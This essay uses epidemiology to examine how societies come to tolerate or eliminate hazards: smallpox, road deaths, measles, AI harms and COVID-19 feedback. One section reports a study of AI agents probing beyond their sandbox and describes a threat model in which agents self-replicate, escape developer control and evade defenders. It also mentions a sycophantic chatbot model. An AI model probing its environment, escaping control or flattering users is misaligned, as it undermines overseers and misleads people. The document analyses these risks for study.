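By about 1950, Europe and North America had eliminated endemic smallpox, and most of the remaining victims lived in poor countries. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide campaign. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, adopted the goal of eradication in 1959 but provided very little money. For several years the WHO put far more effort into its unsuccessful campaign against malaria.

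In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved a special smallpox budget of about $2.4 million a year, by two votes. The intensified programme began in 1967 under the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson. Between 10 and 15 million people caught smallpox that year.

The original strategy for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every endemic country. Late in 1966 the American doctor William Foege, who was short of vaccine during an outbreak in Nigeria, tried a method that needed fewer doses. His team searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, and the outbreak ended although much of the region remained unvaccinated. This was possible because the usual threshold for stopping transmission assumes that immune people are spread evenly through the population, whereas Foege's team vaccinated the people the virus was likely to reach next.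 Smallpox suited this approach because it caused a distinctive rash and spread fairly slowly.

Better equipment helped. Freeze-dried vaccine, which British researchers had perfected in the 1950s, survived tropical heat. A new forked needle used about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, and health workers needed only minutes to teach villagers how to use it.

The Soviet Union and the United States cooperated on eradicating smallpox during the Cold War. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for and helped to staff a campaign in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The intensified programme had cost about $300 million, of which the endemic countries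 paid about two-thirds. The United States alone had been spending around $150 million a year on vaccination and border checks to keep smallpox out.

### Road deaths

American road deaths exceeded 50,000 in 1966. Carmakers and most officials had long blamed careless drivers. Safety researchers replied that people would always make mistakes, but that engineers could design cars to make fewer of those mistakes fatal. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* took this argument to the public in late 1965. A few months later, General Motors admitted that it had hired detectives to investigate Nader, and Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in September 1966.

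William Haddon, a physician trained in public health, was the first head of the new federal safety agency. He analysed crashes much as an epidemiologist analyses a disease. Mechanical energy was the agent that did the damage, and officials could intervene before, during or after a crash. The analogy was useful because the causal steps corresponded, even though crashes are not contagious.

Seat belts show that a safety device may achieve little by itself. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and American law required belts in new cars from 1968. In the early 1980s only about 14 per cent of Americans wore them, as one would expect from the prevention paradox. States began to require their use in 1984, and by the mid-2010s about 90 per cent of people in front seats wore one. The argument for compulsion had also changed. Courtwright, in *Public Health and Public Wealth*, describes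 how officials who had once justified coercion as a way to protect other people came to rely more on social costs. By that reasoning, the state can require drivers to wear seat belts because other people help pay for the injuries of those who don't.

Between 1966 and 2014, deaths per 100 million miles traveled fell from 5.5 to 1.1. The law cannot explain the whole decline, because the rate had already fallen by about two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1966. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks and cancelled the benefit, but most later researchers found a much smaller effect. The federal agency estimates that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, and that seat belts accounted for more than half of them.

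### What made the difference?

There are four common explanations for why societies stop tolerating a hazard: someone invents a new tool, a shock makes the hazard visible, people shift the blame from fate or the victims to policy, or the hazard begins to hurt a group with the power to act.

| Explanation | London's sewers | Smallpox | American road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | No, engineers could already build them | Partly, through better vaccine and needles | Partly, but few people used seat belts at first |
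| Visible shock | Yes, the stench of 1858 | No | A modest one, the General Motors scandal |
| Blame shifts to policy | Partly, after decades of sanitary reports | Yes, once campaigns had cleared whole regions | Yes, from drivers to car design |
| Powerful people affected | Yes, members of Parliament | Yes, rich countries that paid to keep it out | Only weakly in 1966 |

The arrival of a new tool is the weakest general explanation for why societies start to act. A smallpox vaccine existed for more than 160 years before the world set out to eradicate the disease. Doctors have been able to cure most tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. Better tools made the smallpox campaign cheaper and faster, but governments had already decided on eradication.

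A sudden shock can determine when a society acts on a hazard, though smallpox eradication didn't need one. In London, two cholera epidemics killed some 25,000 people without leading to the construction of the sewers. Parliament approved them within weeks in 1858 because of a smell from the Thames that killed few people, if any. Unlike during the epidemics, the people who suffered could pass a law, and a finished plan and a public body to carry it out already existed.

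Explanations for why societies act on hazards all seem stronger than they are if we look only at the hazards that societies eventually acted on. American handguns are a useful check. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at a school in Connecticut, and bereaved parents campaigned for stricter laws. Several states passed them, but the Senate rejected a federal bill the following April. The survey in which Americans rated handguns as the riskiest item, but also as about as safe as they needed to be, took place that August. The shooting and the parents' campaign were not enough to overcome organised opposition and a public that was not demanding lower risk.

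The evidence best supports a combination of explanations. Societies tend to stop tolerating a hazard when people who can act also suffer some of its effects and believe that somebody could have prevented the harm. A shock then speeds up action if a workable plan is ready. Three successes and a few failures are too few to establish a general rule, but they do count against waiting for a disaster without preparing, because the sewers and the smallpox campaign both depended on earlier work.

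### When tolerance is reasonable

Removing some hazards costs more than the harm they cause. In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi complain that Americans spend heavily on reducing risk without looking closely at what they get for the money. They contrast strict emission standards, which can be very expensive for the improvement they bring, with the neglect of nuclear weapons plants, which operated haphazardly. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 life-saving measures in the United States and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year.

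Prevention can also kill people directly. In a WHO trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have caused more deaths than it prevented, although fatal complications affected only about one patient in a thousand each year. Smallpox vaccine killed nine Americans in 1968, nearly twenty years after the country's last outbreak. American health officials ended routine vaccination in 1972, when the disease still existed abroad, because the remaining risk of smallpox no longer justified deaths from the vaccine.

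That tolerance was reasonable because officials had compared the two risks and could reverse the decision if smallpox returned. London long tolerated the state of its river without making any such comparison. A hazard's persistence for generations is therefore poor evidence that removing it would cost too much. Even a reasonable decision to tolerate a hazard can become indefensible when a cheaper tool for removing it appears.

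### How the United States lost measles elimination

Societies can also go back to tolerating a hazard after eliminating it. The United States eliminated measles in 2000. On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's regional office, withdrew that status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia because endemic transmission had returned in all three, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said elimination "is not a trophy that is won once", according to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026).

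The United States had confirmed 5,412 measles cases in 2026 by 12 November. About 7,700 people there have caught the disease since the start of 2025, most of them unvaccinated, and 13 have died, according to CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades*. The vaccine works as well as ever and is easy to get, but fewer parents use it. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that coverage among children entering kindergarten fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26. The drop is small, but coverage was already close to the immunity threshold, and some communities have much lower coverage than the national average.

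CNA links the rise in measles cases to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who for years has spread unfounded doubts about the vaccine. He may well have made matters worse, but he cannot have started the decline in vaccination, because coverage among children who entered kindergarten in autumn 2024 was already down to 92.5 per cent when he took office in February 2025. One explanation for the longer decline is the prevention paradox. In a mostly immune town, a parent who has never seen measles gains very little in any one year from vaccinating one more child, and may worry more about a side effect than about a disease that seems to have gone.

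The United States had a warning in 2019, when outbreaks in under-vaccinated communities around New York lasted for months and nearly ended the country's measles elimination status, according to CBS News' *Americas at risk of losing measles elimination status, U.N. agency warns*. New York State responded by abolishing religious exemptions from school vaccination, but national coverage fell over the following years.

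Governments are now responding to the disease's return. Mexico has given more than 40.9 million doses of vaccine, and Bolivia's health minister says cases have fallen by 83 per cent this year. Canada, which lost its elimination status in 2025, declared its outbreak over in October 2026. A country can regain that status only after 12 months without endemic transmission, and it must then keep vaccinating children even though their parents no longer see the disease.

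## Which AI harms already look like endemic hazards?

Officials could tell that measles had become endemic again in the United States because doctors report confirmed cases and the census gives the number of people at risk. To call an AI harm endemic, researchers need similar evidence from counting one well-defined kind of case in a known population over several years. Very few AI harms have such a record. Signs of mental illness among chatbot users and security flaws in software come closest.

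### Small rates among a billion users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026.

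| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Strong emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the rates have not changed. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear week after week.

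No newer estimate for ChatGPT seems to have appeared. OpenAI's more recent figures instead measure how well its models respond. Its newer models followed safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. That improvement could prevent a lot of harm without changing the 0.15 per cent rate, because the rate describes what users type.

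The estimates also depend heavily on the accuracy of OpenAI's detection system. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.02 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 90 per cent of them but also flags one in every 2,000 other users. It would then flag 0.068 per cent of all users, almost exactly the published figure, and nearly three-quarters of them would be false alarms. A system that missed many cases would instead make the estimates too low. OpenAI gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot correct for either kind of error. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that they also cannot tell how many of these users had psychosis and how many had delusions associated with AI.

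*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It found severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, in 0.076 per cent of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. But this figure counts conversations, not people, and measures potential harm. The classifiers found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, a figure the team considers a likely minimum.

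Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm of this general kind became more common in the feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The harm may therefore not limit itself, because people who enjoy hearing that they are right, unlike people who have lost money to a scam, have no reason to be more careful next time.

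A constant rate of crisis among ChatGPT users would not be enough to make the harm endemic. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by half in about a year, so at a constant rate the number in crisis would have increased by half too. It would level off only when ChatGPT stopped gaining users.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

A rate among users does not by itself show that the product caused the harm, because some of those people would have been ill anyway. The WHO estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. Among 1.2 billion people chosen at random, that would be about 4 million, nearly five times the 840,000 in the table. This comparison does not rule out harm from ChatGPT, since most people with schizophrenia may show no sign of it in a week's conversations.

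Illness may also lead to chatbot use. Someone who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed people once about their psychosis risk and their use of AI, so the results cannot show which came first.

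*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 individual accounts, about half from users and most of the rest from relatives and partners. Delusions were clearly present in 102 of them, most often a belief that the AI was conscious, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the user's belief. Only about a third of the 185 accounts mentioned earlier mental illness. These people came forward because something had gone wrong, so the accounts cannot show how common such cases are.

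*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) is based on the notes of 215,712 people who received mental-health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. It identified 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. In 18 of these cases the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms, and in only 3 did it seem to trigger symptoms in a previously healthy person. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, but 17 were having their first psychotic episode. That share was much higher than among psychotic patients whose notes mentioned AI in other ways, so people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable.

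Bergson and colleagues say that their figure converges with OpenAI's, but the resemblance means little because the two figures measure different things. Theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, and it includes only those whose clinicians recorded that they used a chatbot. OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week. The true number of Vanderbilt patients could be much higher, because many clinicians never ask about chatbots.

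*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that chatbots can make healthy people psychotic: if they could, clinics should be seeing significantly more cases. This is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. If chatbots caused one more case a year per 100,000 users, the total would rise by about 4 per cent, which few health systems would notice, yet 12,000 more people would become ill each year among 1.2 billion users. As in the prevention paradox, a change too small for any individual to notice can matter a great deal in a large population.

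*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, rightly concludes that the evidence cannot yet establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Changes to the product could provide a better test. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 dated from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became known for agreeing with users too readily. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the number of users was also growing and clinicians were becoming aware of the problem. But OpenAI has since retired the model, so if its agreeableness caused much of the harm, new cases per user should have fallen.

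### Software flaws: a steady share of a growing total

Security organisations give each software flaw they publish an identifying number. The total for 2025 was 49,972, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), and forecasters at FIRST, an association of security teams, expected about 59,000 in 2026. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the number had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. It also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit is stable, at only about 1.4 per cent.

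If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4 per cent, there would be about 700 exploited flaws for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026, and VulnCheck has added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones this year. The US government's separate list, which has its own criteria, showed no increase in exploited flaws as of late July, according to The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026).

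The number of recorded software flaws can rise without software becoming less safe, just as more testing finds more cases of a disease even when no more people are ill. A newly recorded flaw may have been in a program for years, and if the maker finds and repairs it before attackers find it, the program becomes safer even though the count rises. Google itself had found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in a single update to its Chrome browser.

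Security flaws found with AI do not seem unusually dangerous so far. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of them in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, according to *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*. The rate for all flaws in that period was about the same, though with only 14 cases, the underlying rate for flaws found with AI could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent.

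The 1.4 per cent figure may also be too low for the newest flaws, because attackers need time to exploit them. VulnCheck put the median delay between publication and first exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, so attackers may not yet have used many of the flaws published since September. Similarly, while an epidemic is growing, dividing deaths by cases understates how deadly the disease is, because many recent patients have yet to recover or die.

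The number of exploited flaws also does not measure the number of victims. Clubic reports that saboteurs recently disabled the refrigerators of about 700 French supermarkets. A single campaign of that kind can do more damage than hundreds of flaws that are each used only once.

Software flaws were endemic long before modern AI, in the sense that programs have always contained some. The 2026 surge looks more like an epidemic of discovery, with a total far above what forecasters thought most likely, though still inside their 90 per cent range. Officials have responded with what epidemiologists call control. In June the US cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines for repairs. Organisations must now give priority to flaws that attackers already exploit and to machines reachable from the internet, and many lesser flaws will stay unrepaired for longer.

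### Attempts at an epidemiology of AI

Company data on users leaves out everyone else. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on it to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. The paper borrows the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice. Ambient exposure comes from systems that affect people whether or not they choose to use AI, such as algorithms that rank the news they see or decide how long they wait in an emergency department.

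In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 57 per cent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among those without a high-school diploma, 73 per cent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree. Less educated people also tend to have worse health, so a simple comparison of users and non-users could make AI look beneficial even if it had no effect on health. No nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes. Parikh and colleagues propose, for instance, following teenagers without depression for a year to see whether heavy chatbot users are more likely to become depressed.

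Such a study would be harder than one on tobacco. Cigarettes change little from year to year, but companies keep changing their chatbots, and chatbots adapt to each user. One person's use can also affect others through shared feeds. With ambient exposure, there may be hardly anyone unexposed to compare with, which is the problem Geoffrey Rose illustrated with his imaginary country of smokers. Parikh and colleagues admit that their two kinds of exposure overlap and that several of the causal roles they suggest for AI are conjectures. They also warn that the comparison with pollution could make ordinary, useful AI look like a poison.

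*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) focuses more on the advice that AI systems give to professionals than on users. The paper starts with cases where people had good reason to act before they understood a mechanism. In the 1850s the London physician John Snow linked cholera to contaminated water without knowing which microbe caused it. A century later Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill showed that smokers had a much higher risk of lung cancer, decades before scientists worked out how smoke damages cells. Tempest-Walters argues that institutions could likewise learn where AI advice tends to go wrong without understanding what happens inside the model.

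The proposed method records each exchange between an expert and an AI system in eight standard fields, including what the expert asked, what the AI recommended and why, and whether the expert overruled it. A second AI system scores how well the recommendation fits official policy and how well the evidence supports the reasons. In a small demonstration, the second system scored treatment plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. When it scored the same plans again, it gave the same policy score 84 per cent of the time and the same evidence score 81 per cent.

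The judge's scores may be consistent without being correct. It rated the specialists' plans highest on policy but put GPT-4 ahead of them on evidence, partly because it gave no credit for evidence outside the guideline it had been given. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this, and also that the judge is the same kind of system as the models it scores. The appeal to Snow and to Doll and Hill is also premature. They could do without a mechanism because they had counted deaths and cancers, but the framework has not yet linked its scores to any harm. That work is planned for the last of three stages of research.

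Other work treats AI agents themselves as the population. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a command line. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a medical science for AI models, including a public-health branch, though much of it is still conceptual. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) reports data from two studies modelled on the Nurses' Health Study, which has followed American nurses since 1976 to learn how habits such as smoking affect their health. Jiang and Colditz treated each agent as a person, the underlying model as its genes and the number of completed tasks as its age.

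The safety study followed 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The exposure was curiosity, defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task did not need. The harmful outcome was probing, defined as going beyond the folder, for example by searching the rest of the computer or trying something the system blocked. Agents probed in 641 of 3,600 task attempts, or 18 per cent. After adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high if the agent had already been curious during that task. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.08 to 3.55, so the true association could be slight or very strong. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing.

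In the reliability study, 106 agents did 20 tasks each and gave a wrong or missing answer 30 per cent of the time. Agents that had more often examined the data before choosing a method made fewer errors on the next task. If that link is causal, getting every agent to examine the data first as often as the top quarter did would prevent about 7 per cent of the errors.

Of the behaviours in this research, probing comes closest to a steady level. Curiosity fell from 32 per cent of the first six tasks to 19 per cent of the later ones, but probing stayed between 17 and 19 per cent, and Jiang and Colditz conclude that waiting would not make it go away. Probing held steady because the same agents kept behaving in much the same way. Unlike measles, it did not spread from one agent to another, and no immunity limited it. Probing is also a broad category that includes harmless acts such as listing the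 contents of another folder.

Jiang and Colditz caution that their findings come from a virtual workplace and may not describe agents in real use, and that some unmeasured trait could produce both curiosity and probing. The second problem is much easier to address here than in the nurses' study, where nobody could make a random half of the nurses smoke. An experimenter could remove the unneeded files for a random half of the agents and see whether those agents probe less. Jiang and Colditz rightly object that an agent told to be curious would only be showing obedience, but removing files requires no instruction.

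### Could AI agents spread like an infection?

For most AI harms, a reproduction number (R) is at best a metaphor. It could apply literally to an AI agent that copied itself to other computers and kept the copies running without human help. Each running copy would be a case, and R would be the average number of lasting copies it made before somebody shut it down. If each copy made another every 10 days and survived for 20 days, R would be 2 and the population would grow. If defenders cut the average survival time to less than 10 days, R would fall below 1 and the population would eventually die out.

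For such a population to persist, the agents would need to run outside their developer's control and have a continuing way to pay for or take enough computing power. They would also have to escape notice long enough to replace lost copies, and to find new ways of surviving when defenders closed off old ones. Available computing power would limit their growth as the number of susceptible people limits the spread of an infectious disease, so even a successful population would level off as computing power ran short.

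Ordinary malicious software can persist long after a fix is available. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008, after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. It survived on machines whose owners had not installed the patch, much as measles can persist in pockets of unvaccinated people.

Epidemiology would be a less reliable guide to agents that could plan. Unlike a virus, an agent might decide to make many copies at once or stay inactive until a search ended. Anyone with a stored copy could restart the population after defenders had removed every running copy, so the removal would be elimination, not eradication. But identical copies might share a weakness, in which case one good detection method could find them all.

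METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, examined this scenario in 2024. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, but gave the scenario lower priority than other dangers. That ranking seems reasonable, because an agent able to support itself while companies and governments tried to shut it down would need broad abilities, and a system with those abilities could do great harm without escaping. People could use it for attacks, or it could speed up the development of even more dangerous systems inside the company that built it. Tests for those abilities would probably also give some warning of self-replication.

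Nobody has confirmed a self-sustaining population of AI agents, so there are no data for estimating R. According to The Business Times, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had breached another company, Hugging Face, but an agent must do more than break into a system to survive there.

### Harms with and without a background rate

| Harm | What people can count | Is the level steady? |
|---|---|---|
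| Mental-health crises among chatbot users | Share of weekly users who show signs | Unknown, with only one estimate for ChatGPT |
| Conversations that may distort beliefs | Share of conversations | Possibly rising |
| Exploited software flaws | Entries on public lists | Share steady, total possibly rising |
| Probing by agents | Share of tasks in one experiment | Steady over 18 tasks |
| Health effects of ambient AI | Almost nothing yet | Unknown |
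| Self-replicating agents | No confirmed cases | No rate exists |
| Catastrophe from very capable AI | No cases | No rate exists |

The first four harms have a measurable rate, but none has enough years of comparable data to call AI's contribution endemic. The rates of AI-related fraud and biased decisions could also become measurable. Police already record fraud, and auditors can test an algorithm's decisions, but the records would have to show whether AI was involved and what the rate had been without it.

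The last two have no background rate, and we can infer little about the risk from the absence of cases. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no AI catastrophe has followed. If the chance of one had been 50 per cent every year, there would still have been a one in 16 chance of four years without one. At 10 per cent a year, that chance would have been about two in three. The AI systems of those years were also weaker than the ones companies are building now.

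## Did policy change the course of COVID-19, or did people's own reactions set it?

Daily counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths exist for most of the world, while AI harms still have no comparable record. After the first weeks of 2020, the effective reproduction number, R, stayed fairly close to 1 in places with very different rules. Some people concluded that the rules made little difference and that people's own fear determined how far the virus spread.

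*Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*, a 2020 working paper by three economists, reported that after the first 30 days of the epidemic, R had hovered around 1 "virtually everywhere in the world", with little difference between places. The published version is more cautious. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2024) report that the growth rate of deaths fluctuated substantially around zero and that differences between places remained large.

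A long run of R values near 1 is also less remarkable than it sounds. One infection led to the next in about five days, so 30 weeks contained about 42 rounds of infection. If R had averaged 1.2, cases would have multiplied about 2,100 times, and the virus would have run out of people to infect. If R had averaged 0.8, cases would have fallen by a factor of about 12,000, and in most places the virus would have vanished. Any place that avoided both outcomes must have had an average R near 1, but this doesn't explain why so many places avoided both.

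### The control-system explanation

In 2020 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the pattern to what he called a control system. Americans closely watched whether things were getting better or worse. When cases rose, officials closed businesses and people saw fewer friends. When cases fell, pressure to reopen grew, even if infections were still high. R therefore returned to 1 from either direction, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature.

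The physicist Jon Machta made a similar argument in a 2020 essay for the Santa Fe Institute. In his model, rising infections push R down, and the economic pain of restrictions pushes it back up. Cases then either settle at a steady level or rise and fall in waves. Waves followed, and governments tightened and relaxed their rules much as he had expected. But looking back in August 2021, Machta thought it was hard to establish what caused them, because the seasons and more infectious variants could also have produced waves.

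A steady R does not show how strong the feedback is, or how much more infectious the virus would have to become to overwhelm it. Mowshowitz faced this problem in December 2020, when scientists in England reported a variant that seemed about 65 per cent more infectious. He gave the reports a 70 per cent chance of being largely correct, thought that no Western country could sustain restrictions tight enough to contain the variant, and warned of a large American wave between March and May 2021. The variant spread across the United States, but that wave never came. Vaccines, immunity from winter infections and warmer weather all helped, so nobody can say how much people's caution contributed.

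### What a steady R can hide

A toy model shows why similar values of R are poor evidence that policy did nothing. Let I be the number of weekly infections per 100,000 people, and let k measure how strongly people and governments react to it. If we ignore immunity,

R = R0/(1 + kI)

Weekly infections (I) hold steady when R equals 1, so I = (R0 − 1)/k. With an R0 of 3 and a k of 0.01, they settle at 200.

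Suppose a government permanently halves R0 to 1.5, perhaps by improving ventilation. R drops at once from 1 to 0.5. Infections fall, people relax and R climbs back to 1. But infections now settle at 50 a week, three-quarters lower than before.

| Situation | R0 | k | Weekly infections per 100,000 | Cut in transmission through caution | Final R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.01 | 200 | 67% | 1 |
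| Government halves R0 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 33% | 1 |
| Society reacts ten times as strongly | 3 | 0.1 | 20 | 67% | 1 |
| Government cuts R0 below 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0% | 0.9 |

A researcher who compared only R would see no difference between the first three rows, although infections differ by a factor of ten. The ventilation policy also lets people live more freely, since their caution needs to cut transmission by only a third instead of two-thirds. Part of a policy's benefit can be a more normal life rather than better health.

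Here caution holds cases steady, and halving R0 always lowers infections by more than half. Halving transmission lowered cases by only 7 per cent in the measles example, where immunity held them steady.

How much the policy lowers infections depends on how people react. Suppose they hardly respond until hospitals are nearly full and then respond sharply. We can model this by replacing kI in the formula with its tenth power. Halving R0 from 3 to 1.5 then lowers the steady level of infections by only 13 per cent. Infections stay close to the level that frightens people, and nearly all the benefit of the policy is greater freedom.

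R is also a poor measure of how much slack a population has. Parlangeli, in *Treating Epidemics as Feedback Loops* (2024), describes two alternative measures from Kris Parag of Imperial College London: how much infections could scale up before the epidemic became unstable, and how long officials could wait before acting. Two places can have the same R today even if only one of them could safely wait another week to act.

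### Similar rules, very different deaths

In the first two years of the pandemic, death rates differed more than a hundredfold between countries, while the average strictness of government rules was fairly similar. Over periods of months, strictness and deaths hardly correlated. Lim, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes*, explain this with a fuller version of the toy model. In their model, transmission falls, after a delay, as recent deaths per head rise, and the reduction has the same form as in the toy model, 1/(1 + k × risk). They estimated k, which they call "responsiveness" and which combines government rules with voluntary caution, for 136 countries.

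At the median level of responsiveness, 0.09 deaths a day per million people were enough to halve transmission. The figure ranged from 0.003 to 2.67 across the middle 90 per cent of countries. In a country of 50 million, that range runs from about one death a week to about 134 a day.

The first and third rows of the table show how this could solve the puzzle. Both societies must cut transmission by two-thirds to stop infections from growing, so their rules may look equally strict on average. But one makes that cut with a tenth as many infections as the other. Governments also tighten their rules in response to rising deaths, so strict rules and high deaths appear together even if the rules work.

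Lim and colleagues estimated responsiveness from data up to March 2021 and compared it with deaths over the next six months. In a regression on 46 countries, a country one standard deviation more responsive than another had about a third of its death rate (95 per cent confidence interval: 15 to 82 per cent). Average strictness, hospital beds and national income had no clear relationship with deaths.

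This is weaker support than it seems. The model estimates responsiveness partly from deaths, so a country where deaths stayed low for a year will tend to look responsive. If deaths stay low for another six months, the forecast succeeds, even if the real reason was geography or a young population. Lim and colleagues controlled for age structure but not for other possible causes, such as recent experience of other epidemics.

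Lim and colleagues also argue that acting early saves lives without placing an extra burden on society, since every country must eventually bring R down to 1. That is nearly right in the toy model. Holding infections at 20 a week takes no more caution than holding them at 200. Getting from 200 to 20 does take extra caution, but only for about a month if R is 0.7. A country that acts before infections reach 200 doesn't need that extra month of caution.

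### Do feedback models fit the data?

Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2023), in *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, fitted a feedback model to weekly case counts from the 50 American states and 110 countries. People in this model loosen or tighten their contacts each week, like a driver using the accelerator and the brake. In simplified notation:

Weekly change in log R = c − a × log(cases) − b × (growth in log cases − log R0)

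Here *a* is the strength of the reaction to the number of cases, *b* is the strength of the reaction to their trend, and *c* is a constant. They set R0 at 2.5 and estimated *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each place.

Cases can hold steady only when people are neither loosening nor tightening their precautions, which happens at one particular number of cases. Below that number, people loosen their precautions and cases rise again. A population that reacts only to current cases and their trend therefore never gets to zero cases.

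Cases could fall to about one a week or fewer if people also reacted to the total number of cases since the pandemic began. That total grows as long as infections continue, so the pressure to tighten measures would keep growing too, and cases could not settle at a higher level. Engineers call this integral control. A car's cruise control uses it to hold its speed on a long hill, where reacting only to the current speed would leave the car slightly too slow. Jadbabaie and colleagues found no state or country that clearly behaved this way, and they estimated that doing so would require measures about ten times as strong as those they observed.

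With parameters estimated from the first 30 weeks, the model's one-week-ahead forecasts accounted for 94.9 per cent of the later variation in national case counts, compared with 94.2 per cent for a combination of more than 30 leading models. The 2022 version of the paper, *Current Implicit Policies May Not Eradicate COVID-19*, adds that a standard model with constant transmission did worse than a flat average in every state. But forecasts one week ahead are fairly easy, because they start from the latest count. A harder test compares each state's predicted steady level with its actual average number of cases per head. The correlation was 0.56, so the predictions captured about a third of the variation between states.

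The finding that no state was on course for zero cases is weak evidence about the states, because zero has no logarithm and no values of *a*, *b* and *c* in the equation could have produced that result. New Zealand had already ended local transmission by June 2020. Its government closed the border and kept strict measures in place until no known cases remained, instead of relaxing them as soon as the trend improved.

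In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) used deaths from the first wave in 20 American locations to compare models with and without feedback. One of their three feedback models uses the same formula as the toy model. Each of the three performed better than a model with constant transmission in at least 18 of the 20 locations, mainly because real deaths rose sharply and then declined slowly. The exceptions in the detailed results for one version were Iowa and New York.

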